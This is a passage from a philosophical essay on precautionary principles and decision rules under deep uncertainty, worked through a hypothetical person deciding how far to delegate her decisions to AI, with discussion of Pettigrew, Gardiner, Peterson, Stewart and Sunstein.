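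For the delegator, U0 is u2 and U1 could be u3. Suppose she now values some arrangement at 90 and limited delegation at 60. She judges that going from the first to the second would be as big a drop as the fall in her valuation of limited delegation if she turned against AI. That drop is 30, so limited delegation scores 60 − 30 = 30 under u3. Suppose she also judges that going from something she now values at 100 to broad delegation, which she now values at 50, would be as big a drop as the fall in her valuation of broad delegation. That drop is 50, so broad delegation scores 50 − 50 = 0 under u3. Under u3, refusing is half as far above limited delegation as limited delegation is above broad delegation, so refusing scores 45, and she has recovered the original scores.

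This method is attractive because she never has to say how strong a desire is in absolute terms. She only has to compare differences, which Pettigrew considers reasonable to ask of people. But her answers need to be quite accurate. If she has overestimated both drops by 20 points, the u3 scores should be 65, 50 and 20, and maximin recommends limiting.

It is also unclear who can make the judgment. Pettigrew has in mind a later self who remembers how she used to feel, but the delegator has to choose before that self exists. She could ask people who have turned against delegation how far their own valuations fell, if she could find enough of them. But maximin needs a comparison between the enthusiast and the opponent, and nobody becomes both. The delegator can compare each of them with her present self and infer how they compare with each other, but no one can check that inference, which contains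 the errors of both comparisons.

Paul objects to the whole approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties when the person should regard them as herself, and that he assumes people can meaningfully compare their utilities before and after a change. Studies of how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggest that such comparisons are hard. The entry describes it as an open question whether any of these methods succeeds, but reports wide agreement that some comparison is necessary if future preferences are to count at all.

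### Briggs on actual and possible preferences

Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs (2015) with first raising the problem of comparing utilities between one person's different selves. Economists had long faced the corresponding problem for different people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which cites Briggs, the chooser in both cases has to compare values between minds that have no access to one another.

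Briggs's answer appeals to prudence, which, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, gives priority to the preferences a person actually has over those she would have had if things had gone differently, but no priority to her present preferences over her future ones. This is plausible as an account of whose complaints matter. If the delegator permits and comes to hate it, her actual selves are the one who chose and the one who hates it. The enthusiast she might have become never exists, so that enthusiast's delight does not compensate them.

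Giving priority to actual preferences is less helpful as a guide to choosing. Before she chooses, the delegator doesn't know which self will be actual, so she still has to weigh one possible self's scores against another's. In some cases the actual preferences also depend on the choice. The man thinking about adoption will favour adopting if he adopts and favour not adopting if he doesn't. The rule seems to support whichever he does, unless he can also say how much better off one life leaves him than the other.

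### Using money as the common measure

Cautious expected utility, which values a gamble at its lowest sure equivalent, avoids scaling the selves' utilities at all. For a person with a set W of utility functions over sums of money, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, write the value of a gamble p as

V(p) = inf over v in W of c(p, v), where c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p(v))

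Here E_p(v) is the gamble's expected utility according to the function v, and v⁻¹ converts that utility back into the sum of money with the same utility. This sum, c(p, v), is the gamble's certainty equivalent under v. The "inf" takes the smallest certainty equivalent across the functions v. Someone facing an even chance of $0 or $10,000 might find any certainty equivalent between $3,500 and $4,500 plausible. If she is cautious, she will pay at most $3,500 for the gamble.

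The zero and unit of each utility function don't affect the result. If we double all of v's numbers and add 50, the gamble's expected utility also doubles and gains 50, so the same sum of money still matches it. In their working paper, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2014) contrast this with an earlier model by Maccheroni, in which the person judges a gamble by its lowest expected utility instead of the lowest matching sum of money. Maccheroni's model is closer to maximin over utility functions, and applying it to the delegator would again require a common scale.

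Suppose each of the delegator's possible selves can name the yearly income exactly as good as each option. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars. Each self ranks the options as she did before.

| Option | u1 | u2 | u3 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 20 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Limit | 35 | 32 | 25 | 25 |
| Permit | 60 | 28 | 5 | 5 |

She chooses to limit, and one reason this differs from maximin's verdict is that refusing no longer has the same score under every function. In the model, only a fixed sum of money has the same score under every function, which is how Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain why many people favour certainty. Refusing keeps decisions in human hands, and her possible selves would put different prices on that way of living.

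The method requires every possible self to value the same currency. The theorem covers gambles over money and requires every function in the set to rank more money above less. Extending it to ways of living assumes that each self would find some sum of money exactly as good as each option, but a self who had stopped caring about money might not be able to name such a sum.

Even if all the possible selves want money, some may want it more than others. Suppose turning against delegation also made money twice as important to the delegator, so that under u3 half as much money would be worth as much to her as each option. The figures in that column would fall to 20, 12.5 and 2.5. The smallest sum for limiting would then be 12.5, against 20 for refusing, so she would refuse. A fall of just over a fifth would be enough to make her refuse, even if she disliked limited delegation no more than before.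 She could measure the options in free time instead, but a self whose decisions AI handles probably has more free time and values an extra hour less.

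## What does a precautionary rule add, and when does it apply?

A chooser who can't put her possible selves on a common scale may still be able to say which lives each of them would find unacceptable. A precautionary rule relies on this coarser judgment. It excludes or restricts an option that carries a realistic threat of unacceptable harm, even if nobody can say how probable the harm is. She can then weigh the remaining options however she likes.

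Governments adopted precautionary rules for pollution and new technology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the regulation of asbestos as an example of what they wanted to avoid. Regulators often disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

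### Harm, knowledge and remedy

*Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) describes precautionary rules as having three parts. A harm condition specifies the outcome to avoid, a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence of the threat is enough, and a remedy specifies the response. For the delegator, the harm could be any outcome with a utility below 20, and the knowledge condition could be a realistic chance that broad delegation leads to such an outcome. The remedy would be not to permit broad delegation.

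Official statements fill in these parts differently. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference agreed in 1992, only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

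Hopster also holds that the worse the harm, the less evidence a chooser needs before acting, and that the remedy should be in proportion to the threat. But the chooser always needs some minimum of evidence. Opponents of 5G phone networks, for example, fear enormous damage to people's health, but the fear seems to have no credible scientific basis, so the size of the feared damage doesn't justify precaution.

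### Excluding an option or shifting the burden of proof

A precautionary rule can be a decision rule, which selects or excludes options. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes this from an epistemic rule, which requires strong evidence before anyone accepts a new technology as safe. Other versions are procedures. The Wingspread Statement, for instance, also calls for an open process that involves the people affected and examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

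The delegator could use the same three parts as a decision rule and reject broad delegation, or as a burden of proof and reject it until the company offering it has shown that customers don't come to hate it.

A model by the economists Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, shows what the burden of proof can achieve. Suppose a regulator has to approve or reject a project that would earn its developer 10. A study costing the developer 1 would reveal whether the project carries a serious hazard, which has a 20% chance of being there. Any damage falls on the public. (The numbers are made up.)

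The developer can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 if it pays for a study. If the regulator approves projects unless someone shows that they are dangerous, the developer earns 10 without a study, so it won't pay for one. If the regulator rejects projects that nobody has studied, the developer earns nothing without a study, so it pays for one.

This matters to the delegator because she mainly lacks evidence, and AI companies are better placed than she is to follow people who have delegated for years. But a company could meet the burden with a survey showing that its customers are content, and she would still have to decide whether their contentment proves anything if delegation has changed what they want.

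### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the use of maximin in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He draws on the special circumstances in which Rawls thought the rule reasonable, and adds a requirement of realism. He would use maximin only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
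- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner (2004) argues that climate change plausibly meets Rawls's conditions. Some of the predicted outcomes are catastrophic, nobody knows the probability of abrupt change, and stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent 2% loss would delay the doubling of Americans' income per head from 2060 to 2062. Someone could reasonably care little about that delay.

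Broad delegation to AI fits the conditions less well. The delegator nearly meets the condition about probabilities. Her credence that she will turn against delegation ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, which is very insecure but isn't complete ignorance. Gardiner's earlier wording requires only that people lack probabilities or have good reason to doubt them, and the delegator has good reason to doubt hers.

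Gardiner's principle doesn't tell her to refuse, because the condition about unacceptable outcomes isn't met. Maximin rejects both permitting and limiting. Permitting could leave her at 0, well below a threshold of 20, but the worst outcome of limiting is 30, which is acceptable. If she compares only limiting and permitting, maximin selects limiting, and the option it rejects does have an unacceptable outcome. The principle can therefore support her in avoiding broad delegation but not in avoiding all delegation.

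In experiments, a single chatbot conversation per case shifted people's moral judgments for two weeks, so it is realistic that years of delegation would change her values. There is much less evidence that she would come to hate delegating and be unable to stop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik holds that analogy and precedent can make a threat plausible even without a probability. By that standard the threat is realistic, since people have come to resent careers and religious communities that once shaped their values.

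Hopster describes a further puzzle about realism that Carter and Peterson raised. A climate model might give an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to collapse by 2050, but the model might be inadequate. To decide whether the threat is realistic, someone has to combine the 18% with their doubts about the model. Similarly, p3 gives the delegator a 0.8 chance of turning against AI, but she may have little reason to trust p3. Hopster thinks the puzzle can be solved for climate change, where there are at least models to assess.

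### When the gains are large

The remaining condition is that the delegator care little about gains, and it is the hardest for her to meet. Refusing guarantees her 45 points, but permitting could give her as many as 55 more than refusing, and limiting as many as 25 more. If AI could manage a chronic illness for her or free her from work she dislikes, she would have good reason to care about the gains.

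She might answer that by her present values permitting is worth only 5 points more than refusing, and that the 55 points exist only for the enthusiast she may become. Gardiner's condition is about what the decision-makers care about, which suggests using present values. But the 0 that makes permitting unacceptable also belongs to a self she may become. If she counts the losses of her possible selves and ignores their gains, her way of counting already favors caution.

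The condition is easier to meet if limiting is the cautious option. If she chooses limiting over permitting, she could miss 30 points under u1, but she gains 10 by her present values. To meet the condition, she would still have to care little about missing those 30 points, which is a large amount.

The economist Jonathan Aldred, whose view the encyclopedia also reports, thinks the condition can be met even when the possible gains are large, because some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. The delegator could say this about being trapped in a life she hates. But then she no longer needs to ask how much she is giving up, which weakens the condition, because that question was meant to keep maximin from being absurdly cautious.

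Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes an alternative that gives extra weight to bad outcomes but still counts the good ones. The chooser starts with an option's worst score and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by some function of the chance of getting at least that much. If she is cautious, she might use the square of the chance. Under p1, permitting has a 0.8 chance of scoring at least 50 and a 0.6 chance of scoring 100, so its value is

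0 + 0.8² × 50 + 0.6² × 50 = 50

Limiting comes to 52.8 by the same method, and refusing stays at 45, so she limits. She would still permit if the gain were large enough, for example if permitting were worth 108 under u1 instead of 100. Under p2 and p3, she would refuse.

This method needs credences, so it can't replace a precautionary rule for someone who has none. But it separates two easily confused motives for avoiding an option, fear of its worst outcomes and dislike of not knowing the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the first motive is the better basis for precaution. On this view, the delegator should worry more about the prospect of being trapped than about the width of her credal set.

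### Whether precaution has a core

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. If a precaution costs almost nothing and every alternative threatens catastrophe, many rules that normally disagree with maximin will also recommend the precaution. Gardiner hoped to understand precaution in general by working outwards from these clear cases, but Steel thinks they don't show which rule to follow when the gains are large, as they are for the delegator.

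*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single principle. It compares precaution to navigation, in which people use different practices at different stages, from first facing a problem to resolving it. These practices don't overlap and can't be ranked from weak to strong.

An example by Sven Ove Hansson, also in the encyclopedia, shows that two rules described as precautionary can recommend opposite choices. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of adding iron acetate is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore recommends doing nothing. But doing nothing could be 7 points worse than adding iron acetate, while adding it could be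 at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, so minimax regret recommends adding it. Hansson thinks maximin is the precautionary rule here, while Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret.

Steel replies to those who accept many precautionary principles that the principles must have something in common, and so some unity, or else "precautionary" is an empty label. The delegator doesn't need to settle this, but she has to say which rule she is using and why. She can't appeal to precaution in general, because she should refuse to delegate under maximin but limit the delegation under minimax regret.

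### Harm by whose values?

A regulator who sets a limit on a poison can assume that people will later still object to being poisoned, but the delegator can't assume that her own objections will last, because her choice may change her values. An outcome may be unacceptable by the values she has now, the values she will have later, or both.

In the running example, permitting scores 50 by her present values and 0 if she turns against it. Suppose she also thinks broad delegation might make her so compliant that she would never again decide anything for herself, and would be delighted with this. She now scores such a life at 10, but would then score it at 100. With a threshold of 20, the possible readings of "unacceptable" give different answers.

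| Result of permitting | Present score | Later score | Unacceptable by present values? | By later values? | By either? | By both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She turns against delegation | 50 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| She is content with a life she now rejects | 10 | 100 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If only her present values count, the rule protects her from becoming compliant but not from becoming miserable. She could reply that she already cares about not being miserable later. In that case she should lower the present score of 50 for a future in which she turns against delegation.

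If only her later values count, the contented life is no harm. The rule would then be too easy to satisfy, because any arrangement could pass if it changed people enough to like it, including a prison that gave inmates a drug to make them love being there.

Counting an outcome as harmful if either set of values rejects it closes both gaps, but it rules out a great deal. Someone who now finds family life unbearable could never have children, even if he would come to love them and be glad of the change. Requiring both sets of values to reject the outcome rules out too little, since neither result in the table would then exclude permitting.

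Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a person should defer to a later self's values only if that self is more enlightened, meaning that she has become aware of more possibilities and hasn't changed in some other way that makes her judgment worse. The delegator's contentment would count if it came from discovering that making decisions had never mattered to her as much as she thought, but not if the AI had simply worn down her wish to decide.

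This is a good test of contentment but a poor test of misery. Suppose she turned against delegation out of mere prejudice. She would understand no more than before, but she would still have to live a life she hated. So it seems reasonable to always count later misery as harm, but to let later contentment excuse an outcome she now rejects only if she became content by understanding more. On this reading, permitting is unacceptable in the first row of the table, and whether it is acceptable in the second depends on how she came to be content.

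She still has to judge from her present position what would count as understanding more, and a later self may disagree. Sebo and Paul (2021) point out in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that choices which change what people care about limit both individual and collective planning. A government that set a threshold of unacceptable harm for AI would base it on its population's current values, which AI might change.

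### Outcomes nobody has listed

We can check the harm condition only against outcomes we have thought of. Limiting passes a threshold of 20 because its lowest listed score is 30, but it could have worse results that aren't in the table. Steele and Stefánsson's catch-all column, headed "??", is for results like these.

They argue that she can give the catch-all a value without knowing what is in it. She asks how a later self who was more aware, but otherwise had the same beliefs and preferences, would value it. If she isn't sure, she takes an average. In the simplest case, where she expects to learn of new possibilities without changing in any other way or revising her probabilities for the columns, the value of option f in column E is

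v(f(E)) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(f(E))

where each vᵢ⁺ is a value function that her more aware self might have, and P(vᵢ⁺) is her credence that she will have it.

Suppose she gives the catch-all a credence of 0.1, divides the remaining 0.9 in the same proportions as p1, and values the unforeseen results of limiting at 40. Limiting then scores 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58. Permitting scores 63 plus a tenth of the value she gives its unforeseen results, so she should still permit unless that value is below −50. If she thinks her more aware self is equally likely to value them at 50 or −170, the average is −60, and she should limit.

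Grant and Quiggin doubt that people can do this calculation. Someone who doesn't know what she is missing has no sound basis for assigning well-defined probabilities or values, though she may infer from past experience that she is probably missing something. They therefore treat precaution as a heuristic, a simple rule that narrows the options before she calculates anything. In its strong form, the heuristic excludes every option that is open to unfavourable surprises, as long as at least one option is not open to them.

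They show the benefits and drawbacks with a model like the one about the regulator, except that the chooser bears the damage herself. Suppose the project is again worth 10, and she knows of a possible problem that would do 4 in damage on average. She expects to gain 6, so she goes ahead. She doesn't know about the serious hazard, which has a 20% chance of being present and would do 50 in damage on average. An outside observer who knew all this would put her expected result at 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−40) = −3.2.

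If she follows the strong form, she rejects the project and gets 0. She can't pay 1 for a study either, because she would be worse off than doing nothing if it revealed the hazard. Grant and Quiggin find this too conservative. Their modified form allows an option that is open to bad surprises if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. She can then pay for the study and go ahead only if it finds no serious hazard, which gives her 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 on average. They prove that with such a fallback, the modified form does better than the strong form if a bad surprise has a probability below one half.

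Permitting has no fallback, because the delegator would be unlikely to get her decisions back, so both forms of the rule exclude it if refusing is secure. Limiting passes the modified form if she can take her decisions back and the most she could lose is less than the gain she expects over refusing when nothing surprising happens. That gain is 15 points under p1 but only 2 under p2.

A change in values can also disable the fallback. Grant and Quiggin assume that someone who discovers a hazard will want to avoid it. If limited delegation slowly made the delegator compliant, she would still have the right to take her decisions back but would no longer want to. She would need a protection that doesn't depend on her later wishes, such as an arrangement that ends after a year and can be renewed only after she has spent a period deciding for herself.

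*A preference model for choice subject to surprise* (Grant and Quiggin 2014) builds the heuristic into a complete theory of preference that sorts options into three groups. Any option that might have an unforeseen bad result ranks below the certainty of the worst result the chooser can foresee. An option whose unforeseen results could only be good ranks above the certainty of the best result she can foresee, and ordinary options rank in between. Within each group she uses a more standard rule. The theory is coherent but extreme. If she thinks permitting might have an unforeseen bad result, she has to prefer a guaranteed life worth 0 to her over permitting, even though permitting could also bring her 100.

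### Why expect surprises to be bad?

Avoiding surprises in general makes sense only if bad surprises are more common or larger than good ones. In *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2004) argues that bad surprises predominate when people rely on a model of a problem they don't understand well. Every model leaves something out, and he thinks the omissions usually make its estimates too optimistic.

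Forecasts can be too optimistic because forecasters often use the most likely value of each quantity, which ignores the rare and very bad results that also tend to be possible. Problems also tend to make each other worse. And a forecaster who compares acting now with never acting leaves out the value of waiting until more is known. Quiggin cites evidence that forecasts of this kind have typically overestimated the returns on investment projects.

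These reasons apply quite well to the practical side of delegation. People consider handing decisions to AI because they have noticed benefits such as saved time and better advice, so these are probably in the table. It is easier to overlook a gradual loss of skill, or several AI systems making the same mistake at once.

But surprises aren't bad in every field. Grant and Quiggin themselves give scientific research as a field of favourable surprises, since its purpose is to find things that nobody expected. Steele and Stefánsson think the inference should depend on the type of decision. For example, someone who has changed careers before may have found some of the surprises moderately good and others moderately bad.

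Quiggin's argument is weakest for surprises about values. If the delegator's values tend to adapt to her circumstances, as they may after a calamity, an unforeseen change that may be a loss by her present values may look better to her once she has undergone it. So she can't decide whether to expect bad surprises until she has decided whether to judge them by her present values or her later ones.

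### The effect of a threshold

Suppose she has answered these questions, counts later misery as harm, and treats any outcome below 20 as unacceptable. The precautionary rule then excludes permitting, because it could realistically leave her at 0. She uses expected utility to choose between limiting and refusing. Refusing scores 45. Limiting scores 60 under p1 and 47 under p2, so she limits under either of those. She refuses under p3, because limiting scores 37.

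The result depends on where she sets the threshold.

| Unacceptable if below | Excluded | Choice under p1 | Choice under p2 | Choice under p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Permit | Limit | Refuse |
| 20 | Permit | Limit | Limit | Refuse |
| 40 | Limit and permit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Any threshold above 0 and no higher than 30 gives the same choices as 20, so she doesn't need to set it precisely. Within that range, the rule changes her decision only under p1, where she gives up 10 points of expected utility to make sure she doesn't end up at 0. Unlike maximin, the rule lets her delegate some decisions if the evidence is fairly encouraging.

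The sacrifice can be much larger. If she were 99% confident that she would embrace delegation and gave a 1% chance to turning against it, permitting it would be worth 99 and limiting it 69.6. The rule would still exclude permitting it if she treated a 1% chance as realistic. This is a milder version of Harsanyi's objection about the plane. So the probability below which she may ignore a threat matters more here than the exact threshold of harm.

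The threshold makes her less dependent on a common scale if she lets each possible self decide which outcomes it would find unacceptable. Suppose we add 25 points to every score under u3. The worst score for permitting rises to 25, so a fixed threshold of 20 would no longer exclude it. But that self's own threshold would also rise, from 20 to 45, and would still exclude permitting. The expected-utility comparison between limiting and refusing wouldn't change either.

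If each self sets its own threshold, though, a self who is very hard to please can exclude almost any option. The gloomy self, who is miserable whatever happens, might find all three options unacceptable, leaving the delegator with none.

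## Are precautionary rules consistent, and do they leave any option open?

A precautionary rule is no use to a chooser if it contradicts something else she has good reason to accept or excludes every option she has, and critics have made both criticisms. The best-known version of the first comes from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who published two theorems in 2006 and concluded that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between options. He defends this conclusion against later objections in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017).

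### Two acts with the same chance of catastrophe

Peterson's first theorem concerns the rule that a chooser should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to lead to a catastrophe, and should be indifferent between them if both are equally likely to lead to one.

Suppose two companies each offer the delegator an arrangement that she could never reverse.

| Offer | Catastrophe | Good result | Poor result |
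|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 1% | 39% | 60% |
| Second company | 1% | 60% | 39% |

The chances of catastrophe are equal, so the second clause makes her indifferent. But the second offer is the first with the chances of a good and a poor result swapped, and it is obviously better. Under Peterson's covariance condition, an act is better the less likely it is to have a bad outcome, if everything else is equal. She must therefore prefer the second offer, which contradicts her indifference.

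Peterson also assumed that the chooser can rank all her options and never prefers one act to another that does at least as well in every state. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves the contradiction without either assumption. His proof swaps a bad catastrophe with a worse one. For example, one act might have a 0.4% chance of killing a thousand people and a 0.6% chance of killing a million, while another has those chances reversed. Each has a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the rule treats them as tied, although the second act is clearly better.

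Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution can drop the tie clause. When two acts are equally likely to end in catastrophe, the chooser can then decide between them on other grounds. For example, she could first minimise the chance of catastrophe and then maximise expected utility, which would satisfy covariance. The delegator's precautionary rule, which excludes options that could realistically leave her below 20, has no tie clause, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it.

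### Accepting more risk for a larger benefit

The second theorem uses a weaker rule, which *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out in detail. Under this rule, the chooser must prefer the act that is less likely to lead to catastrophe, but only if the two catastrophes are equally bad, neither has a negligible probability, and one is sufficiently more likely than the other. Peterson thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject this rule.

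We can test the rule on two more irreversible arrangements. Each could leave the delegator at 100, 50 or 0, and she counts 0 as a catastrophe.

| Arrangement | Chance of 100 | Chance of 50 | Chance of 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50 |
| Riskier | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55 |

If ten percentage points is a large enough difference to count, the rule forbids the riskier arrangement. But someone who weighs risks against benefits could reasonably accept that arrangement, because it doubles her chance of the best result.

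Peterson expressed the idea of weighing risks against benefits as an Archimedean condition. Under this condition, if a person's ordinary prospects get worse, some noticeable drop in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it. Steel objected that when likelihoods have no precise numbers, any judgment about which change exactly makes up for another is arbitrary. Stewart shows that the theorem doesn't need an exact balance. He assumes only that the riskier act is acceptable in at least one pair of acts like the two in the table. The weak rule allows no such pair, so it directly contradicts this assumption.

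The two assumptions contradict each other so directly that the theorem can't show which one to give up. Boyer-Kassem (2017) had already made this point about Peterson's version in his reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. He concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis. Someone who thinks no benefit can make up for a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe will reject the Archimedean condition without contradicting herself.

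This position is consistent but very demanding, because the delegator would have to turn down the riskier arrangement even if its best result were worth 10,000 instead of 100. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, observes that most defenders of precaution as a decision rule accept some trade-offs to avoid being so absolute. One way is to ignore small differences in the chance of catastrophe, but he proves that, given some further assumptions, this leads to circular preferences.

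Suppose the delegator ignores differences in risk of less than one percentage point. Arrangements A, B and C carry a 1%, 1.8% and 2.6% chance of catastrophe, and each is otherwise better than the one before. She prefers B to A and C to B, because each step adds only 0.8 points of risk. But C is 1.6 points riskier than A, so she prefers A to C.

### Unknown likelihoods and values that conflict

Boyer-Kassem also argues that the theorems don't cover the cases where people most want a precautionary rule. Peterson compares acts by their possible outcomes, so someone must be able to list them. But nobody foresaw damage to the ozone layer when manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons. Peterson replies that his theorem requires only that a chooser could rank the outcomes if she had more information. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihoods but not for values, because a person who knows everything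 about a policy may still be unable to say how many lives an economic gain is worth. He doubts that anyone could extend the theorem to outcomes whose values can't be compared.

Stewart does extend it. He represents deep uncertainty with a set of probability functions, like the delegator's, so some events can't be ranked against each other by likelihood. Instead of a preference ranking, he assumes only that, given any list of options, the chooser can say which are acceptable.

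The delegator's case shows why this allows for conflicting values. Suppose she is torn between u1, under which she embraces delegation, and u3, under which she turns against it, and accepts any option that is best under at least one of them. Permitting is best under u1 and refusing is best under u3, so she accepts both, without thinking that one is better or that they are equally good. She doesn't accept limiting, which is second-best under both. Peterson suggested that if a chooser can't compare two options and may choose one of them, she may also choose the other. Stewart uses a case with this structure to show that a reasonable chooser can violate that principle. His theorems don't depend on Peterson's suggestion, because they hold for any method of picking acceptable options. A defender of precaution therefore can't avoid the theorems' conclusions just by saying that some values can't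 be compared.

The theorems still don't cover someone who can't list any outcomes or compare any likelihoods. Stewart allows the list to be vague and provisional, but doubts that precaution has any interesting use without one. Stefánsson thinks people are almost never that ignorant. In his example, a policymaker considering solar geoengineering to cool the planet might judge that it makes a climate catastrophe less likely and an unforeseen harm more likely, even though she can't put a number on either change. The delegator is less ignorant than the policymaker, since all her probability functions assign u3 a probability of at least 0.2.

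Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's weak rule compares only the likeliest fatal possibility for each act. He imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on his example, suppose one plan would kill the team in any of five situations, each with a 6% chance, and the other would kill them in one situation with a 15% chance. No two of the situations can happen together. The rule compares 6% with 15% and favours the first plan, although that plan has a 30% chance in total of killing the team. If someone described the five situations as one, the rule would favour the second plan. Stewart's version avoids this problem because it applies only to acts with exactly one catastrophic outcome each and counts every situation that leads to that outcome.

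### Whether precaution should come first or second

Stewart suspects that the conflict arises because the chooser tries to weigh trade-offs and take precautions at the same time, so he suggests that she do one after the other. She first keeps only the E-admissible options, then uses gamma-maximin to choose among them. This is Levi's rule, except that the second step compares lowest expected utilities instead of worst outcomes.

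In the original example, this rule leads the delegator to the same choices as gamma-maximin alone, but the first step can matter if she has more options. Suppose the community that has given up AI offers her a place, worth 95 under u3 and 10 under u1 and u2. Refusing is then no longer E-admissible, because joining beats it if her credence in u3 is above about 0.41, and limiting beats it if her credence is lower. With the widest set, the lowest expected utilities of the remaining options are 37 for limiting, 27 for joining and 15 for permitting, so she limits, even though refusing would guarantee her 45. Stewart expects some people to object to such results on the grounds that a large gain in security is worth some sacrifice elsewhere.

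Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that the chooser avoids catastrophe first and maximises expected utility second. As Stefánsson explains in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, the chooser uses two utility functions. The first gives −1 to a catastrophe and 0 to everything else, so an option's expected score is the negative of its probability of catastrophe. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits, and matters only if two options tie on the first.

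If the delegator counts any result below 20 as a catastrophe, permitting is the only option that risks one. She then chooses between refusing and limiting by expected utility, as she did under her own precautionary rule.

Stefánsson objects that this rule can give a tiny difference enormous importance. He imagines a government that is about to reject a lockdown because the economic gain outweighs the illness its experts predict. Then its least trustworthy expert warns that one more patient might need intensive care, which would bring the total to the number the government counts as catastrophic. Under the rule, no economic gain could now justify staying open. Similarly, the delegator could accept some chance of a life worth 20 in return for a large benefit, but no benefit could make up for any extra chance of a life worth 19.

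Stefánsson argues that if the boundary is vague, which seems more sensible, the rule either allows choices that go in a circle or leaves situations in which nothing is permissible. He accepts that the rule may still be useful in practice. Its defenders agree, arguing that a simple rule may lead to better decisions than a calculation with numbers nobody trusts.

### When every option threatens harm

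The other main objection is that the precautionary principle forbids every option. Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the principle is incoherent in its strongest forms. In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, he explains that regulation always creates risks of its own, so the principle bans the very measures it requires and threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". For example, opponents of genetically modified crops fear long-term damage to the environment, while supporters say the crops could reduce hunger in poor countries, so both growing and banning them risk serious harm.

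The delegator has been fairly safe from this objection because refusing scored 45 under all three candidate functions. We can add a fourth, u4, for the possibility that refusing goes badly because everyone around her relies on AI and she comes to hate having to make every decision herself.

| Option | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 45 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Limit | 70 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
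| Permit | 100 | 50 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Because caution might backfire in this version, both rules lead her to compromise. With a threshold of 20, the precautionary rule now excludes both refusing and permitting, so she limits. Maximin, which recommended refusing before, now also recommends limiting.

But suppose partial delegation would relieve her of so little that limiting is worth only 10 under u4. All three options could now leave her below 20, so the rule excludes all of them. Under maximin she would still limit, because the worst score for limiting is 10, while the other options' worst scores are 5 and 0. Maximin can't exclude every option on a finite list, because at least one must have the best worst outcome, and maximin doesn't require that outcome to be good enough.

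A defender of the threshold rule could change it so that when every option is unacceptable, the chooser picks one with the smallest chance of an unacceptable result. Suppose the delegator gives u4 a credence of 0.1 and divides the rest in the same proportions as p1. Permitting then has an 18% chance of leaving her below 20, while refusing and limiting each have a 10% chance. She chooses limiting because it has the higher expected utility, 55 compared with 41 for refusing. But this method requires her to judge whether u3 or u4 is more likely, and she may not be able to.

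She could also look for a better option. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out that "precautionary measure" can mean giving up a risky activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, or repairing it afterwards. The delegator could refuse for now but arrange for help with her decisions if she becomes overwhelmed. If that raised the value of refusing from 5 to 25 under u4, refusing would pass the threshold again.

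### Pascal's wager and realistic threats

Neil Manson's version of the objection, which Turner and Hartzell discuss, concerns a rule he calls the catastrophe principle. Under this rule, the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require precautions. Pascal argued similarly that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The usual reply to Pascal is that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to protect themselves. Manson makes a similar objection to the catastrophe principle, that any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe in the long run.

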